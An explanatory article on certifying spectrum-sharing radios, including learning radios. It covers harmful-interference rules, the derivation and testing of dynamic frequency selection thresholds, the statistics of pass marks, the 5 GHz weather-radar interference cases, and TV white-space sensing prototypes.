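# Certifying learning radios that share spectrum

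## Shared radio bands, interference rules and radios that learn

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that radars, broadcasters, telephones and wireless networks use to send signals. Governments divide it into bands and decide who may transmit in each. In a shared band, systems with different owners and purposes transmit alongside each other, though they were not designed to work together. Newcomers usually must not interfere with users who have prior rights to the band. To avoid interference, some newcomers choose their own frequency and power from moment to moment, and researchers have built radios that learn how to choose. A regulator has to approve such a radio before it goes on sale, and must therefore judge how it will behave in places that no laboratory has reproduced.

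### Why radios share bands

For a long time, regulators kept radio users apart. Woyach's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Building trust into light-handed regulations for cognitive radio*, describes this as drawing boxes in frequency, space and time. Signals spill a little outside their band and bounce off buildings, so regulators left empty margins around every box. Inside its box, each licence holder had to deal only with its own interference.

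The scheme was easy to enforce, but it wasted a lot of spectrum because each allocation had to be big enough for its owner's busiest hour and stayed reserved for years. By Woyach's account, the last available allocation, at 700 MHz, sold at auction in 2008 for about $20 billion, though on average only 5% of the usable spectrum was active at any given place and moment.

Spectrum sharing lets new users transmit in the idle parts of a band already assigned to someone else. The user with prior rights, such as a radar or a television station, is called the incumbent. CommLawBlog's *Finding the Harm in Harmful Interference* (2009) describes how the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates civilian radio in the United States, ranks users. Two primary services that share a band must each avoid causing the other harmful interference. Secondary users have to give primary users the same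 protection, but they get none in return and have to put up with whatever interference primary users cause. Unlicensed devices, which include home Wi-Fi, rank last. They must protect both groups and accept interference from everyone.

### Harmful interference in law and in decibels

The ranking depends on the term "harmful interference". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates spectrum between countries, defines interference broadly, as any loss of performance or information that unwanted energy causes in a receiver, according to its *Radio Interference backgrounder*. US law has adopted the ITU's wording. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Terms and definitions*, interference is harmful if it "endangers the functioning" of a radionavigation or other safety service. The threshold is higher for other services, where interference is harmful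 only if it "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" them.

The definition of harmful interference sets no numerical threshold for "seriously" or "repeatedly". Tenhula and Frank (2025) write in *The Untold History of “Harmful Interference”* that regulators adopted the definition in the late 1940s and have changed it only slightly since. They note that critics often call it vague and ambiguous. The federal list also defines permissible interference, which stays within the kind of numerical criteria engineers use. These criteria come from the ITU's regulations, its recommendations or special agreements.

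The numbers are in decibels (dB), which express the ratio of two powers as ten times its base-10 logarithm, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB is a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. The unit dBm expresses a power relative to one milliwatt. So 0 dBm is one milliwatt, 20 dBm is 100 milliwatts (a plausible output for an indoor Wi-Fi access point), and −90 dBm is a billionth of a milliwatt.

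Every receiver also produces some noise of its own, and a signal much weaker than that noise is hard to recover. The interference-to-noise ratio (I/N) compares the unwanted power arriving at the receiver with this noise. For radars between 2.9 and 3.1 GHz, ITU (2000) recommends −6 dB as the protection level. In plain ratios:

I/N = −6 dB, so I = 10^(−6/10) × N ≈ 0.25 N

N + I ≈ 1.25 N, and 10 × log10(1.25) ≈ 1 dB

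Interference at the limit is therefore a quarter of the noise, and it raises the total by about 1 dB. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) calls the effect desensitisation, because the radar needs a stronger echo to detect the same target. Echoes from widespread rain weaken roughly with the square of distance, so a quarter more noise shortens the range at which a radar can detect rain of a given strength by about a tenth.

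The ITU's −6 dB figure covers all interferers together. If ten identical devices reach the radar equally strongly, each must stay at −16 dB, but a manufacturer cannot know at the time of sale how many other devices will be nearby. The legal definition concerns the service that suffers, and I/N concerns power at the incumbent's receiver, whereas a laboratory testing a new product can measure only what leaves the transmitter. How these quantities relate depends on distance, walls, antenna direction and the number of other devices, which all vary with where the device is used.

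### From software-defined radios to radios that keep learning

Four kinds of radio are easy to confuse. A software-defined radio is one whose frequency range, modulation or maximum power can be changed in software, without changing the hardware. The term describes how the radio is built, so a software-defined radio may always use the same channel. The US rules in the eCFR apply the formal label more narrowly, requiring a radio to be certified as software-defined only if someone other than the manufacturer is likely to modify the software that controls its transmissions.

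An adaptive radio changes its frequency, power or timing in response to its surroundings. Many do so by fixed rules that engineers wrote. The main example with a regulatory history is dynamic frequency selection (DFS), which requires some 5 GHz devices to detect radar and leave its channel. Such a radio follows the same rule even if it ends up on a different channel every day.

A learning radio derives its decision rule from data. In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026) trained simulated radars to share a 100 MHz band with one another and with recorded and simulated signals that stood in for incumbents. About every 205 microseconds, each radar picks a centre frequency and a bandwidth. Its reward is mainly the bandwidth it used without collision, minus a weighted penalty for bandwidth that overlapped with another signal. Further terms discourage abrupt changes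 and lingering in occupied frequencies. Over many rounds of trial and error, the radar learns to make choices that earn higher rewards. The resulting rule exists only as the numerical weights of a neural network.

The last two kinds differ in what happens after training. For the recorded signals, Elliott and colleagues trained on 80% of each recording and evaluated on the remaining 20%, with random exploration switched off. A manufacturer could sell a radio in that state, with its weights frozen. Its rule might be impossible to read, but the same history of inputs would produce the same transmission next year as today. If the manufacturer leaves the learning switched on, the rule can change after the laboratory has tested it, and two units from one production line come to behave differently as they gather experience in different buildings. Elliott and colleagues point out that each radar's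 transmissions change the conditions that the others face, so even a frozen radio faces changing conditions when the radios around it are still learning.

Regulators have few terms for radios that learn. Around 2005 Cohen and Stewart, in *Spectrum Regulations for Ad Hoc Wireless Cognitive Radios*, found no US or international regulation that defined "cognitive radio", the usual name for a radio that senses its surroundings and adjusts itself. An ITU working group had a tentative definition, under which such a radio "can be trained". The federal list of definitions in force in June 2026 defines software-defined radios and adaptive systems, but still not cognitive radio.

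Most of the regulatory record concerns software-defined radios and adaptive radios with fixed rules, but much of it also applies to learning radios. They have the same trouble detecting whether an incumbent is present, and their emissions add to their neighbours' in the same way. Past failures are a better guide to learning radios than past successes. A learning radio would have faced the same difficulty that led a fixed-rule radio to disturb a radar, and would have added problems of its own. When a fixed-rule radio avoided interference, that may have depended on the rule not changing.

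### What ordinary certification establishes

Certification is the regulator's approval of a radio model, given after tests and before sale. In the United States, the manufacturer first takes a sample to an accredited laboratory that the FCC recognises, as the FCC's *Approval Guide* requires. The laboratory measures the sample's emissions against the limits for its band and writes a report. A separate certification body then reviews the application and decides whether to approve the model. Certification bodies must also test some samples of the products they have approved once these are on the market. There were 39 such bodies, 23 of them in the United States, when the FCC tightened its supervision of them in *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026).

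Under eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, the grant covers every later unit that is identical to the tested sample, allowing for the variation expected from mass production. It has no built-in expiry date and normally stands until someone revokes, withdraws or surrenders it. To issue it, the certification body has to find only that the equipment is "capable of complying" with the technical standards.

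Test laboratories also limit their claims. In September 2018, one laboratory spent about two and a half weeks checking whether a commercial Wi-Fi access point detected radar properly. The front page of the resulting report, Aerohive Networks' *Dynamic Frequency Selection (DFS) Test Report* (2018), carries the caution that the results "relate only to the samples tested". Applying those results to every unit on sale assumes that the units are alike. That assumption is fair for soldered components and fixed software, but it fails for radios designed to keep learning after they leave the factory.

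The procedure works well for simple equipment. A wireless doorbell with one channel and one power level has a single mode, so one set of measurements covers nearly all of its behaviour. In *Time-Limited Leases For Innovative Radios*, Chapin and Lehr explain that the procedure relies on testing a device in all its operating modes before the first sale, and that it has worked reasonably well for decades. They say it is now breaking down because even a cheap modern radio can have so many internal states, and so many transitions between them, that checking them all would be prohibitively expensive. Existing tests already check only part of a radio's behaviour. Chapin and Lehr attribute the problem to complexity, which is just as hard to check in hardware, although people often blame software.

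The simulated radars receive each snapshot of the band as a row of 1,024 entries, each marking a slice of spectrum as occupied or free. That allows 2^1024 different snapshots, a number with 309 digits, and the radars base their choices on several consecutive snapshots. Any test campaign can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

This objection does not apply to limits built into the hardware. If the hardware cannot exceed a certain power or leave a certain band, a laboratory can confirm that, and the result holds whatever the radio later learns. Limits that depend on context, such as "transmit here only if no radar is using the channel", are harder to certify because designers have to build assumptions about the surroundings into the radio. Chapin and Lehr observe that such assumptions are hard to validate before large-scale deployment and gradually become false as the world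 changes. A regulator who grants permanent approvals can accept only very conservative assumptions.

### A network behind one building

Woyach's thesis gives a short example of a context in which laboratory testing fails. A group of radios is meant to use a television channel where no viewer would notice. Each radio measures whether the television signal is present, which is called sensing. One radio can easily miss a weak signal, so the radios pool their readings and decide as a group whether the television tower is far enough away.

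Pooling readings helps as long as the nodes fail independently. Suppose each of ten nodes has a one-in-ten chance of missing the tower because something blocks the signal. If the obstacles are unrelated, all ten nodes miss it together once in ten billion cases. But if all ten are behind the same building, that building blocks every reading, so ten readings are no better than one and the network treats the channel as free. When it transmits, it may interfere with nearby television sets that are outside the building's shadow and had been receiving the tower well.

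Every node in this example works as designed, so a laboratory could test each one and find nothing wrong. The fault lies in where the nodes were placed after they were sold. Woyach concludes that such a network will never pass a certification test. The rules can also prohibit a harmless network. In another of Woyach's examples, an operator builds an entire network underground, inside metal enclosures, beneath a television tower. This network would disturb nobody, but it would be illegal because the same equipment could cause significant interference above ground.

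Woyach uses these cases to argue for sanctions on radios that interfere after deployment. How far the cases count against certification depends on how much certainty a regulator demands. A regulator that accepts a small failure rate might approve the pooled network if it had a good estimate of how often installers place all the nodes behind one wall, but bench measurements do not provide that estimate. The FCC was cautious and allowed sensing in the television bands only for devices that could each detect a signal of −114 dBm unaided, about four millionths of a billionth of a watt. Woyach reports that almost none of the idle television spectrum was recoverable with a threshold that strict.

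### Three things a certifier may want to know

Calling a radio "safe" can refer to any of three separate findings. The first is that the rule would protect incumbents if every radio followed it. The second is that the radio obeys the rule under test. The third is that the radio will still obey the rule later and elsewhere, in units the laboratory never tested. Woyach similarly distinguishes what a device should do, can do and will do, and remarks that engineers tend to treat "can" and "will" as the same.

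The wording of a rule affects whether it is harder to show that the rule is right or that a radio obeys it. "Cause no harmful interference" is right almost by definition, but a laboratory has no incumbent to ask whether interference occurred. "Stay silent if the combined readings show no room" is easy to test, but the network behind the building would obey it and still ruin somebody's reception. Ordinary certification establishes that a radio obeys the rule under test and little more. Even a US grant is conditional. The eCFR describes equipment that has been shown to be capable of compliance, provided that nobody makes an unauthorised change and the owner maintains and operates it properly.

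Even with radios that don't learn, it has been hard to ensure that they keep following the rules after the test and in other places. Genco, in slides from the US government's spectrum laboratory, concluded from years of 5 GHz sharing that no technology solution is "fire and forget". A radio that retrains itself makes this harder because its own behaviour also changes after the test.

### An access point near a weather radar

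To illustrate the three findings, suppose a hotel two kilometres from an airport installs a 5 GHz access point that learns which channels to use. Its reward is the amount of data it delivers to guests. The airport runs a terminal Doppler weather radar, which measures gust fronts, wind shear and microbursts to keep aircraft safe near the runway. NTIA (2012), the agency that manages the US government's own use of spectrum, reports that its engineers traced interference with such radars to some 5 GHz devices that were supposed to detect radar and change channel. In Europe, weather radars use 5600 to 5650 MHz. The *Recommendation on C-Band Meteorological radars design* (2017), from EUMETNET, the network of national weather services, is based on the premise that a wireless network on a radar's channel will interfere with it.

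If guided only by its reward, the access point would probably learn to choose the radar's channel. The channel is quiet because neighbouring devices that comply with the rules have left it. The radar's beam sweeps across the hotel only briefly on each rotation, so the access point loses little data. The access point also gets no signal from the radar when the radar's picture deteriorates.

In a rough calculation, a 20 dBm signal from an access point loses about 113 dB over two kilometres of clear air at this frequency, so −93 dBm arrives. Spread over a 20 MHz channel, that is about −106 dBm in each megahertz, against receiver noise of roughly −110 dBm. The interference-to-noise ratio is then about +4 dB, which is about ten times the −6 dB level that the ITU recommends for radars at lower frequencies. The hotel's walls might reduce the ratio by 10 or 20 dB, and the radar's dish adds several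 tens of decibels whenever it points at the hotel.

In one respect, the radar is easier to protect than television viewers. It transmits and receives through the same dish, so a wall that blocks its pulses from reaching the access point also weakens the access point's signal on the way back. Television viewers are in different places from the tower, so the network behind the building could fail to detect the tower's signal and still interfere with their reception.

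For this access point, the certifier first has to ask whether leaving a channel after detecting pulses of a certain strength protects a radar two kilometres away. A laboratory can then play artificial radar pulses to a sample unit and time how long it takes to leave the channel. It is harder to establish whether the unit in the hotel will still leave after eight months of learning from guests' traffic, and much depends on what the learning can change. If it only ranks channels that a fixed detector has already cleared, the laboratory's result may still hold. If it can also adjust the detector or decide how often to listen, the laboratory test is weak evidence of how the hotel's unit will behave.

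## Testing a radio that detects other users for itself

The hotel's access point would come under dynamic frequency selection (DFS), so the certifier would rely on the radio's own ability to detect radar. The most detailed history of DFS is *Lessons Learned from the Development and Deployment of 5 GHz Unlicensed National* (2019), by Sanders, Drocella and colleagues. They are NTIA engineers who helped develop DFS, tested the first devices and later investigated the failures, so they know the subject firsthand but are partly judging their own work.

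DFS had to work without any change to the radars, which ruled out the simpler approach of having the radar report interference, since the harm occurs in its receiver. Instead, the access point has to infer from the radar pulses it receives how strongly its own signal reaches the radar. NTIA proposed channel monitoring of this kind in 1996, but the FCC did not adopt it at the time. In 2003 an international conference made DFS a condition for using two 5 GHz bands for wireless networks. The FCC finalized the test procedure in June 2006, and products were on sale by July.

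### From harm at the radar to a threshold at the access point

NTIA first had to find out how much interference a radar can tolerate. Almost no published work existed on this, and the measurements took several years and roughly a million dollars. Radars began to lose targets at an interference-to-noise ratio of −6 dB, the same level the ITU recommends for radars at lower frequencies. At 0 dB, where interference equals the receiver's own noise, the losses were substantial.

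Sanders and colleagues show how to turn this limit into a detection threshold. In a bandwidth of 1 MHz, thermal noise at room temperature is −114 dBm. They add 1 dB for the noise of the radar's electronics and 1 dB for losses, which gives −112 dBm. The tolerable interference is 6 dB lower:

−114 + 1 + 1 − 6 = −118 dBm

The next step concerns the path between the two. Let L be the total loss in decibels between the radar and the access point, including the effect of the radar's antenna. If L is the same in both directions, then:

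interference at the radar = device power − L

pulse power at the access point = radar power − L

Subtracting one line from the other removes L:

pulse power at the access point = radar power − device power + interference at the radar

For a one-megawatt radar (90 dBm), a four-watt device (36 dBm) and interference at the limit:

90 − 36 − 118 = −64 dBm

If an access point receives the radar's pulses at less than −64 dBm, its own signal will reach the radar too weakly to interfere with it. The access point does not need to measure the distance, the walls in between or the direction of the radar's dish. A dish transmits much less power sideways than forwards, but it also receives much less from the side, so the two effects cancel.

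The federal rule in eCFR's *Unlicensed National Information Infrastructure Devices* sets the detection threshold at −64 dBm for devices that radiate between 200 milliwatts and 1 watt. The threshold is −62 dBm for devices that radiate less than 200 milliwatts, if they also radiate less than 10 dBm in each megahertz. Both figures are averages over one microsecond and assume an antenna that receives equally well from every direction.

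The exact agreement with the calculation is partly a coincidence. Four watts is the limit in a neighbouring band that does not require DFS. In the DFS bands the limit is one watt, for which the same calculation gives −58 dBm. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that the final thresholds were negotiated and that the arithmetic only shows the principle. The extra 6 dB of sensitivity is useful when the radar is weaker than a megawatt. For a quarter-megawatt radar and a one-watt device, the calculation gives −64 dBm again.

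The hotel's access point has plenty of margin for detecting radar. It transmits 20 dBm spread over 20 MHz, or about 7 dBm in each megahertz, so it stops harming a one-megawatt radar once the path loss exceeds 125 dB. At that loss, the radar's pulses still arrive at −35 dBm, which is 27 dB above the access point's −62 dBm detection threshold. The access point should therefore detect the radar even over a path that weakens the signal 500 times more than this.

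### Where the calculation can fail

The loss cancels only if the sensing antenna and the transmitting antenna share a path to the radar. In US networks, usually only the access point senses radar. Its clients (the laptops, phones and rooftop receivers that connect to it) follow its instructions and need no detector of their own. The developers of DFS accepted this early on because a detector would have made clients too expensive.

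Suppose an internet provider puts its access point in a valley and one client on a ridge overlooking an airport. The ridge keeps the radar's pulses from reaching the access point, so the network stays on the channel, even though the client has a clear line to the radar. Sanders and colleagues know of no case where this has happened, but they consider it possible. Some countries require clients, as well as access points, to detect radar.

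The problem is smaller inside the hotel. A guest's laptop might be on a balcony facing the runway while the access point is in an interior corridor. Pulses from a one-megawatt radar lose 113 dB over the two kilometres and reach the balcony at about −23 dBm, even when the dish points elsewhere and adds no gain. The building would have to weaken them by another 39 dB before they fell below the access point's threshold.

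The calculation also assumes that the radar transmits and receives on the same frequency. But in one mode, the radars that track rockets at Cape Canaveral send pulses at 5690 MHz to a transponder on the rocket, which replies at 5765 MHz. An access point using 5765 MHz could interfere with the radar's reception without receiving a radar pulse on its own channel. Staff at the range estimated that 90% of their interference problems arose in the band around this reply frequency, where the FCC has never required DFS. Extending the requirement to that band would probably do little to protect the transponder link, since the only signal to detect would come from the 400-watt transponder.

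The calculation also covers only one device at a time, whereas the radar's limit applies to all of them together. Government and industry engineers considered the total when they modelled urban, suburban and rural networks before agreeing on the rules, but their result depends on how many devices people later installed.

Finally, a device may still interfere with a radar after leaving the radar's channel. Every transmitter spills some power outside its own channel, and the original rules allowed a device to move to the next one. Some newer devices with wider channels still affected weather radars after they had moved. Manufacturers would not build these devices until the rules were in place, so NTIA could not measure the spill before then. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2012), the third part of NTIA's investigation, later reported the measurements.

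### The certification test

The laboratory first switches on the access point and checks that it listens for 60 seconds before transmitting. In one run, the laboratory sends a burst of artificial radar pulses during the first six seconds of that minute, and in another, during the last six. The access point must detect the burst both times and stay off the channel.

The longest part of the test takes place while the network is in use. The laboratory loads the channel with data and sends radar bursts at random moments. In the early tests, the data was a video file streamed from one computer to another. Once the access point detects a burst, the whole network has 10 seconds to leave the channel. During that time it may transmit for only about 260 milliseconds in total, 200 at first and about 60 more to coordinate the move. It must then stay off the channel for at least 30 minutes and listen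 for another 60 seconds before it returns.

Sanders and colleagues reproduce a recording of a prototype from about 2005. The test equipment sent its pulses about 0.8 seconds into the recording, just as the access point was finishing a packet of data. The access point stopped its normal traffic and sent four short messages telling its clients to change channel. It sent the last one at 1.25 seconds and then went silent.

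Timing of this kind is easy to check, but detection is harder because it depends partly on chance. The access point monitors the channel only in the gaps between packets, and some test bursts last at most two or three milliseconds, so a single long packet can hide an entire burst. The test therefore consists of many trials, with pass marks below 100%.

Detecting radar also takes more than measuring power. Devices were first meant to change channel whenever the received power exceeded the threshold, but bench tests in 2004 showed that this would not work on its own. A neighbour's Wi-Fi can easily exceed −62 dBm too. The parties agreed that manufacturers could use algorithms that look for features of radar signals, such as pulse width and the time between pulses. The threshold sets how weak a pulse the access point must detect, but the manufacturer's algorithm determines which patterns count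 as radar. If the algorithm does not recognise a radar's pattern, the margin in the hotel's calculation does not help.

### Why the test pulses match no real radar

NTIA and the FCC deliberately avoided testing devices with exact copies of the radar signals in the band, and Sanders and colleagues explain why. The government keeps the details of some signals secret. The rule is also supposed to protect radars that nobody has built yet. And if the test used a few known signals, designers could program their devices to recognise only those.

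The last concern came from tests in spring 2004, when Cisco, Motorola and Atheros sent prototypes to NTIA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. The prototypes had trouble detecting the test signals, and government engineers concluded that most of the algorithms recognised only the individual signals listed in the draft procedure. Some designers had assumed that there was only one model of radar in the band to detect. The government responded by randomising the signals, over the industry's objections. Each trial now draws its pulse widths, intervals and pulse counts from ranges meant to cover existing and future radars.

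Machine-learning researchers handle a similar problem by testing a model on data withheld from its training, as Elliott and colleagues did with a fifth of each recording. Random test bursts serve the same purpose. The designer knows the ranges they are drawn from but not which bursts will be drawn, so memorising examples doesn't help.

Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good score on them shows that the model can handle new examples of a familiar kind. The DFS test has a similar limit. A manufacturer can generate as many practice bursts as it likes from the published ranges, so a high score shows that the device recognises signals within those ranges. The test does not check whether the people who chose the ranges covered the real radars.

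In late 2005, NTIA engineers checked the procedure against real radars. They took prototypes to McGregor Range, an army site in New Mexico, and tested them against military radars, one of which Genco describes as classified. The results led to final adjustments of the pass marks and persuaded federal agencies that the test worked. These trials were better evidence than any number of artificial bursts, but only for radars like those at the range.

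### What the pass marks prove

The FCC's April 2016 procedure, which Sanders and colleagues reproduce, applies the following signals while the network is in use. Times are in microseconds.

| Test signal | Pulse width | Time between pulses | Number of pulses | Detections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 518–3,066 | 18–102 | 18 of 30 |
| Type 2 | 1–5 | 150–230 | 23–29 | 18 of 30 |
| Type 3 | 6–10 | 200–500 | 16–18 | 18 of 30 |
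| Type 4 | 11–20 | 200–500 | 12–16 | 18 of 30 |
| Types 1–4 together | – | – | – | 96 of 120 |
| Type 5 (long pulses that sweep in frequency) | 50–100 | 1,000–2,000 | 8–20 bursts of 1–3 | 24 of 30 |
| Type 6 (frequency hopping) | 1 | 333 | 9 per hop | 21 of 30 |

Take one of the first four types on its own. If a device detects each burst with probability p, independently of the others, the number of detections in 30 trials follows a binomial distribution. The chance of reaching the pass mark is:

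P(pass) = sum over k from 18 to 30 of C(30, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(30 − k)

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 30. For p = 0.5 the sum is about 0.18, so a device that misses half of all bursts of one type still has about an 18% chance of reaching the mark for that type. A score of exactly 18 out of 30 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 43%.

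The combined mark of 96 out of 120 is much stricter. A device that detects half of all bursts of every type has less than one chance in ten billion of reaching it. A device with a true detection rate of 75% reaches it about 12% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% reaches it about 95% of the time. The test is good at rejecting devices that are mediocre at detecting every type of burst.

The test is much worse at rejecting a device that is weak on only one type. Suppose a device always detects types 1, 2 and 3 but detects type 4 only half the time. The first three types give it 90 detections, so it needs only six more to meet the combined mark. It can then fail only by missing the 18-out-of-30 mark for type 4, and it has an 18% chance of reaching that mark. If the manufacturer submitted the same design three times, the chance of at least one pass would be 45%. A regulator that allows repeat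 tests therefore needs to know about failed attempts.

Even a perfect score proves less than one might expect. If a device misses a fraction q of bursts, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

After 30 trials without a miss, a device's true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, and after 120 it could be 2.5%. Showing that a device misses fewer than one burst in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than one in a million takes about three million. NTIA's equipment recorded for at least 12 seconds per trial, so three million trials would take more than a year of continuous testing.

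For DFS, such low miss rates may not be necessary. The pulses of a type 1 burst fill about 53 milliseconds, the time a one-degree beam takes to pass a fixed point if the radar turns once every 19 seconds. The access point gets a new chance to detect such a radar on every turn. A device that catches only half of the sweeps would miss ten in a row about once in a thousand times, and ten turns take just over three minutes. Sanders and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that if there is any chance of detection per unit of time, detection will eventually occur.

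This reasoning holds only when misses are due to chance, for instance because a packet covered the burst. If the algorithm does not recognise the radar's pattern, the device misses the tenth sweep for the same reason as the first. The radios behind one building had the same problem, since one obstacle blocked all of their readings. More trials with the standard waveforms would not reveal the algorithm's failure, because the 3/n figure applies only to signals drawn from the ranges in the table.

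### Certified devices that missed a weather radar

In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed interference to its terminal Doppler weather radars, which operate between 5600 and 5650 MHz. The interference was worst in San Juan, Puerto Rico, followed by the New York City area. Engineers from NTIA, the FAA and the FCC spent two weeks in San Juan and traced the interference to individual 5 GHz transmitters.

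Some causes of the interference had nothing to do with the test. One device was an illegal import without DFS, and several owners had altered their equipment, for example by fitting other antennas. Some operators had turned DFS off by choosing another country in the settings. But a few units seemed to be legal, unmodified and properly installed, and they still interfered with the radar. NTIA (2010) investigated why some devices failed to detect the radar.

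Weak signals were probably not the reason. San Juan's terrain is rugged, and local internet providers had put their links high up, often on mountains with a direct view of the radar. Under the DFS calculation, a device should detect a radar most easily from such places.

The engineers continued their work in Oklahoma City, where the FAA keeps a weather radar of the same type for engineering, so tests would not disturb an airport. NTIA (2011) describes the controlled laboratory and field tests of the devices. According to Sanders and colleagues' summary, some devices could pass the certification test but not reliably detect the actual radar. Other models, certified with the same waveforms, detected it without trouble. Because both kinds had the same approval, a buyer or regulator could not tell them apart by their certificates.

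The fault was in the test itself, because its artificial pulses did not represent an important incumbent well enough. The devices obeyed the rule as far as the laboratory could determine, and the threshold was not obviously wrong. Sanders and colleagues conclude that such flaws may come to light only after several manufacturers' models are in use. That may be a little too forgiving, because they also say that, in hindsight, the first products should have gone to a few chosen sites near weather radars and other 5 GHz radars. Engineers could then have corrected the test before the devices went on general sale.

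### A suspension, new waveforms and a remaining gap

The FCC suspended new DFS certifications for nearly three years while the investigation continued. Sanders and colleagues say the industry then began to police its own installation practices, largely to avoid another suspension. The threat of a suspension puts strong pressure on manufacturers, but a suspension doesn't affect units already on rooftops.

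NTIA and the FCC also added test waveforms that more closely resembled the weather radar's pulses. This partly abandoned the principle that the test should not imitate particular radars, but it was probably the right decision. Testing only with broad ranges had missed a radar that protects aircraft, but switching entirely to known radars would have encouraged narrow algorithms like those of 2004. Using both reduces each risk, though someone still has to know which radars to include.

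In 2014 the FCC revised its technical rules and measurement procedures to protect weather and other radars in the DFS bands. It adopted a stricter way of measuring the power that spills outside the band, which in effect tightened the limit by about 10 dB. Devices must now also look for radar across the whole width of their signal.

The 2016 procedure still left out an important group of incumbents. The radars that track rockets at Cape Canaveral normally send 160 pulses per second, because each pulse has to travel up to 500 nautical miles and back before the next one leaves. The interval between pulses is about 6,250 microseconds, roughly twice the longest interval in the test. These radars can send up to 1,280 pulses per second, well within the tested range. Sanders and colleagues suspect that someone saw the higher rates in a database while DFS was being developed and assumed that devices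 would detect the radars.

On several occasions, operators at Cape Canaveral pointed a radar's main beam at the sources of interference in the DFS band to force the devices off the frequency. None of the devices changed frequency. The pulse rate is the most likely explanation, but this is unproven because some of the devices may have had DFS switched off. If it is correct, a device could detect every burst in the certification test and still never respond to these radars.

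The most general lesson Sanders and colleagues draw is that when a test is too easy, developers "tend to build devices that only meet the reduced requirements". They base this on experience and give no figures. The history they recount mostly supports them. The 2004 prototypes recognised the signals in the draft procedure, and the industry tried to have the long pulses removed from the test until the government gave some industry staff a classified briefing on the radars. But some manufacturers' devices detected the weather radar even when the test did not require it.

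A company can design its product around the test without acting in bad faith. Manufacturers had no equipment of their own for generating radar pulses, and their engineers had never worked with radar. When three companies brought prototypes to Boulder in 2005, some of their engineers saw for the first time what their devices were supposed to detect. They soon had the devices working reasonably well. The test was their main source of information about radars, so anything missing from it was likely to be missing from the product too.

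Good tests are also expensive to maintain. The original test equipment took about two years of engineering work, worth roughly $650,000. NTIA buys some devices in shops and retests them, partly because firmware updates have accidentally broken DFS in certified products, but it can afford only a handful each year. Sanders and colleagues believe that DFS prevents most harmful interference at most times and places. They give no failure rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody has a reason to report a device that leaves a radar's channel as it should.

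The DFS rule has changed little. In June 2026 the eCFR still had the thresholds of −62 and −64 dBm, the 60-second check, the 10-second limit for leaving a channel and the 30-minute wait before returning. The test waveforms are in a separate FCC procedure. The FCC has turned its attention to a neighbouring band, which it covers in *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026).

### Testing a detector that learns

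The DFS test would work for a learned detector without much change, because a laboratory can send pulses to a neural network just as it does to a hand-written program. The government agreed not to ask manufacturers how their algorithms worked, and the negotiators chose to test behaviour partly because nobody could review millions of lines of code for every product.

The hotel's access point could have such a detector. Its manufacturer might train the network on millions of simulated bursts from the published ranges, and the detector might then pass the test with an almost perfect score. That score would be good evidence that the detector recognises signals within those ranges, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise a radar outside them, because nobody knows in advance how a network will respond to a pattern unlike any in its training.

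The access point could in principle close this gap by learning on site, since the airport radar's pulses reach the hotel with every turn of its antenna. But US rules, according to Sanders and colleagues, forbid DFS devices from collecting or storing the characteristics of the radar pulses they receive, so the access point could not lawfully build up a set of examples. It also gets no feedback when it misses a pulse, and it is still rewarded for delivering data.

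Learning can also make a radio worse at detecting radar even if its detection algorithm stays the same. In the laboratory, technicians set how busy the channel is. In the hotel, the access point might learn that longer packets and shorter gaps deliver more data in the evening, when many guests are watching films. It would then spend less time listening than it did during the test and miss more of the radar's sweeps. To rely on the result, the certifier would have to run the trials with the heaviest traffic pattern that the access point could learn to produce.

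## Moving the decision to transmit into a certified database

A radio does not need to detect incumbents if it can look up which channels are free at its location. The FCC adopted this approach in the television bands after considering radios that would listen for stations themselves, much as DFS devices listen for radar. The unused television channels, known as white spaces, differ from town to town. In 2007 and 2008, engineers at the FCC's laboratory in Maryland tested whether prototype radios could find them.

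### Prototypes that listened for television

The FCC had asked for comments on requiring such radios to detect digital television at −116 dBm. *Initial Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices* (Jones and Phillips, 2007) reports the first round of tests, on two prototypes. Prototype A detected digital signals reliably only at −95 dBm or above, about 126 times the proposed level. Prototype B detected them at −115 dBm on the bench but was never field-tested, because its manufacturer warned that it "cannot tolerate much jostling", according to TV Technology's *FCC White Space Device Study Reveals Problems in Detecting DTV Signals*.

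The engineers took prototype A to four sites, all of them homes that already received digital television over the air. They compared its reports with what was on each channel:

| What was on the channel | How often prototype A reported it free |
|---|---|
| Analogue station | 19.4% |
| Digital station that the home's television could receive | 58.2% |
| Digital station too weak for the home's television | 85.4% |
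| No station expected | 85.2% |

The last two rows are almost the same, so the device's report carried no information about weak digital stations. Even for stations that people in the house could watch, the report was wrong in 40% of cases at the best site and 75% at the worst. The builder later found that the sensing function had not been working properly, so these figures are a poor guide to what sensing could achieve.

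Wireless microphones were even harder to detect. Theatres, studios and sports venues use them on vacant television channels, and their signals are narrow and intermittent. Prototype A generally failed to detect them and often misidentified them as television signals. Prototype B could detect a microphone signal as weak as −120 dBm in the middle of a channel, but when the engineers fed it a very strong one, it also reported microphones on six other channels.

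For the second round, Adaptrum, Microsoft, Motorola, Philips and Singapore's Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R) sent five new prototypes. *Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices Phase II* (Jones, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) found all five much more sensitive than prototype A. The prototypes detected a clean digital signal at levels between −116 and −126 dBm. With recordings of real broadcasts, which include echoes and fading, the range widened to between −106 and −128 dBm.

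The serious weakness was that some devices lost 60 to 70 dB of sensitivity when a moderate or strong station occupied the next channel. A device that could normally detect a station at −120 dBm would then need about −55 dBm, roughly three million times as much power. In a city with many stations, there is often a strong station on the channel next to a weak one.

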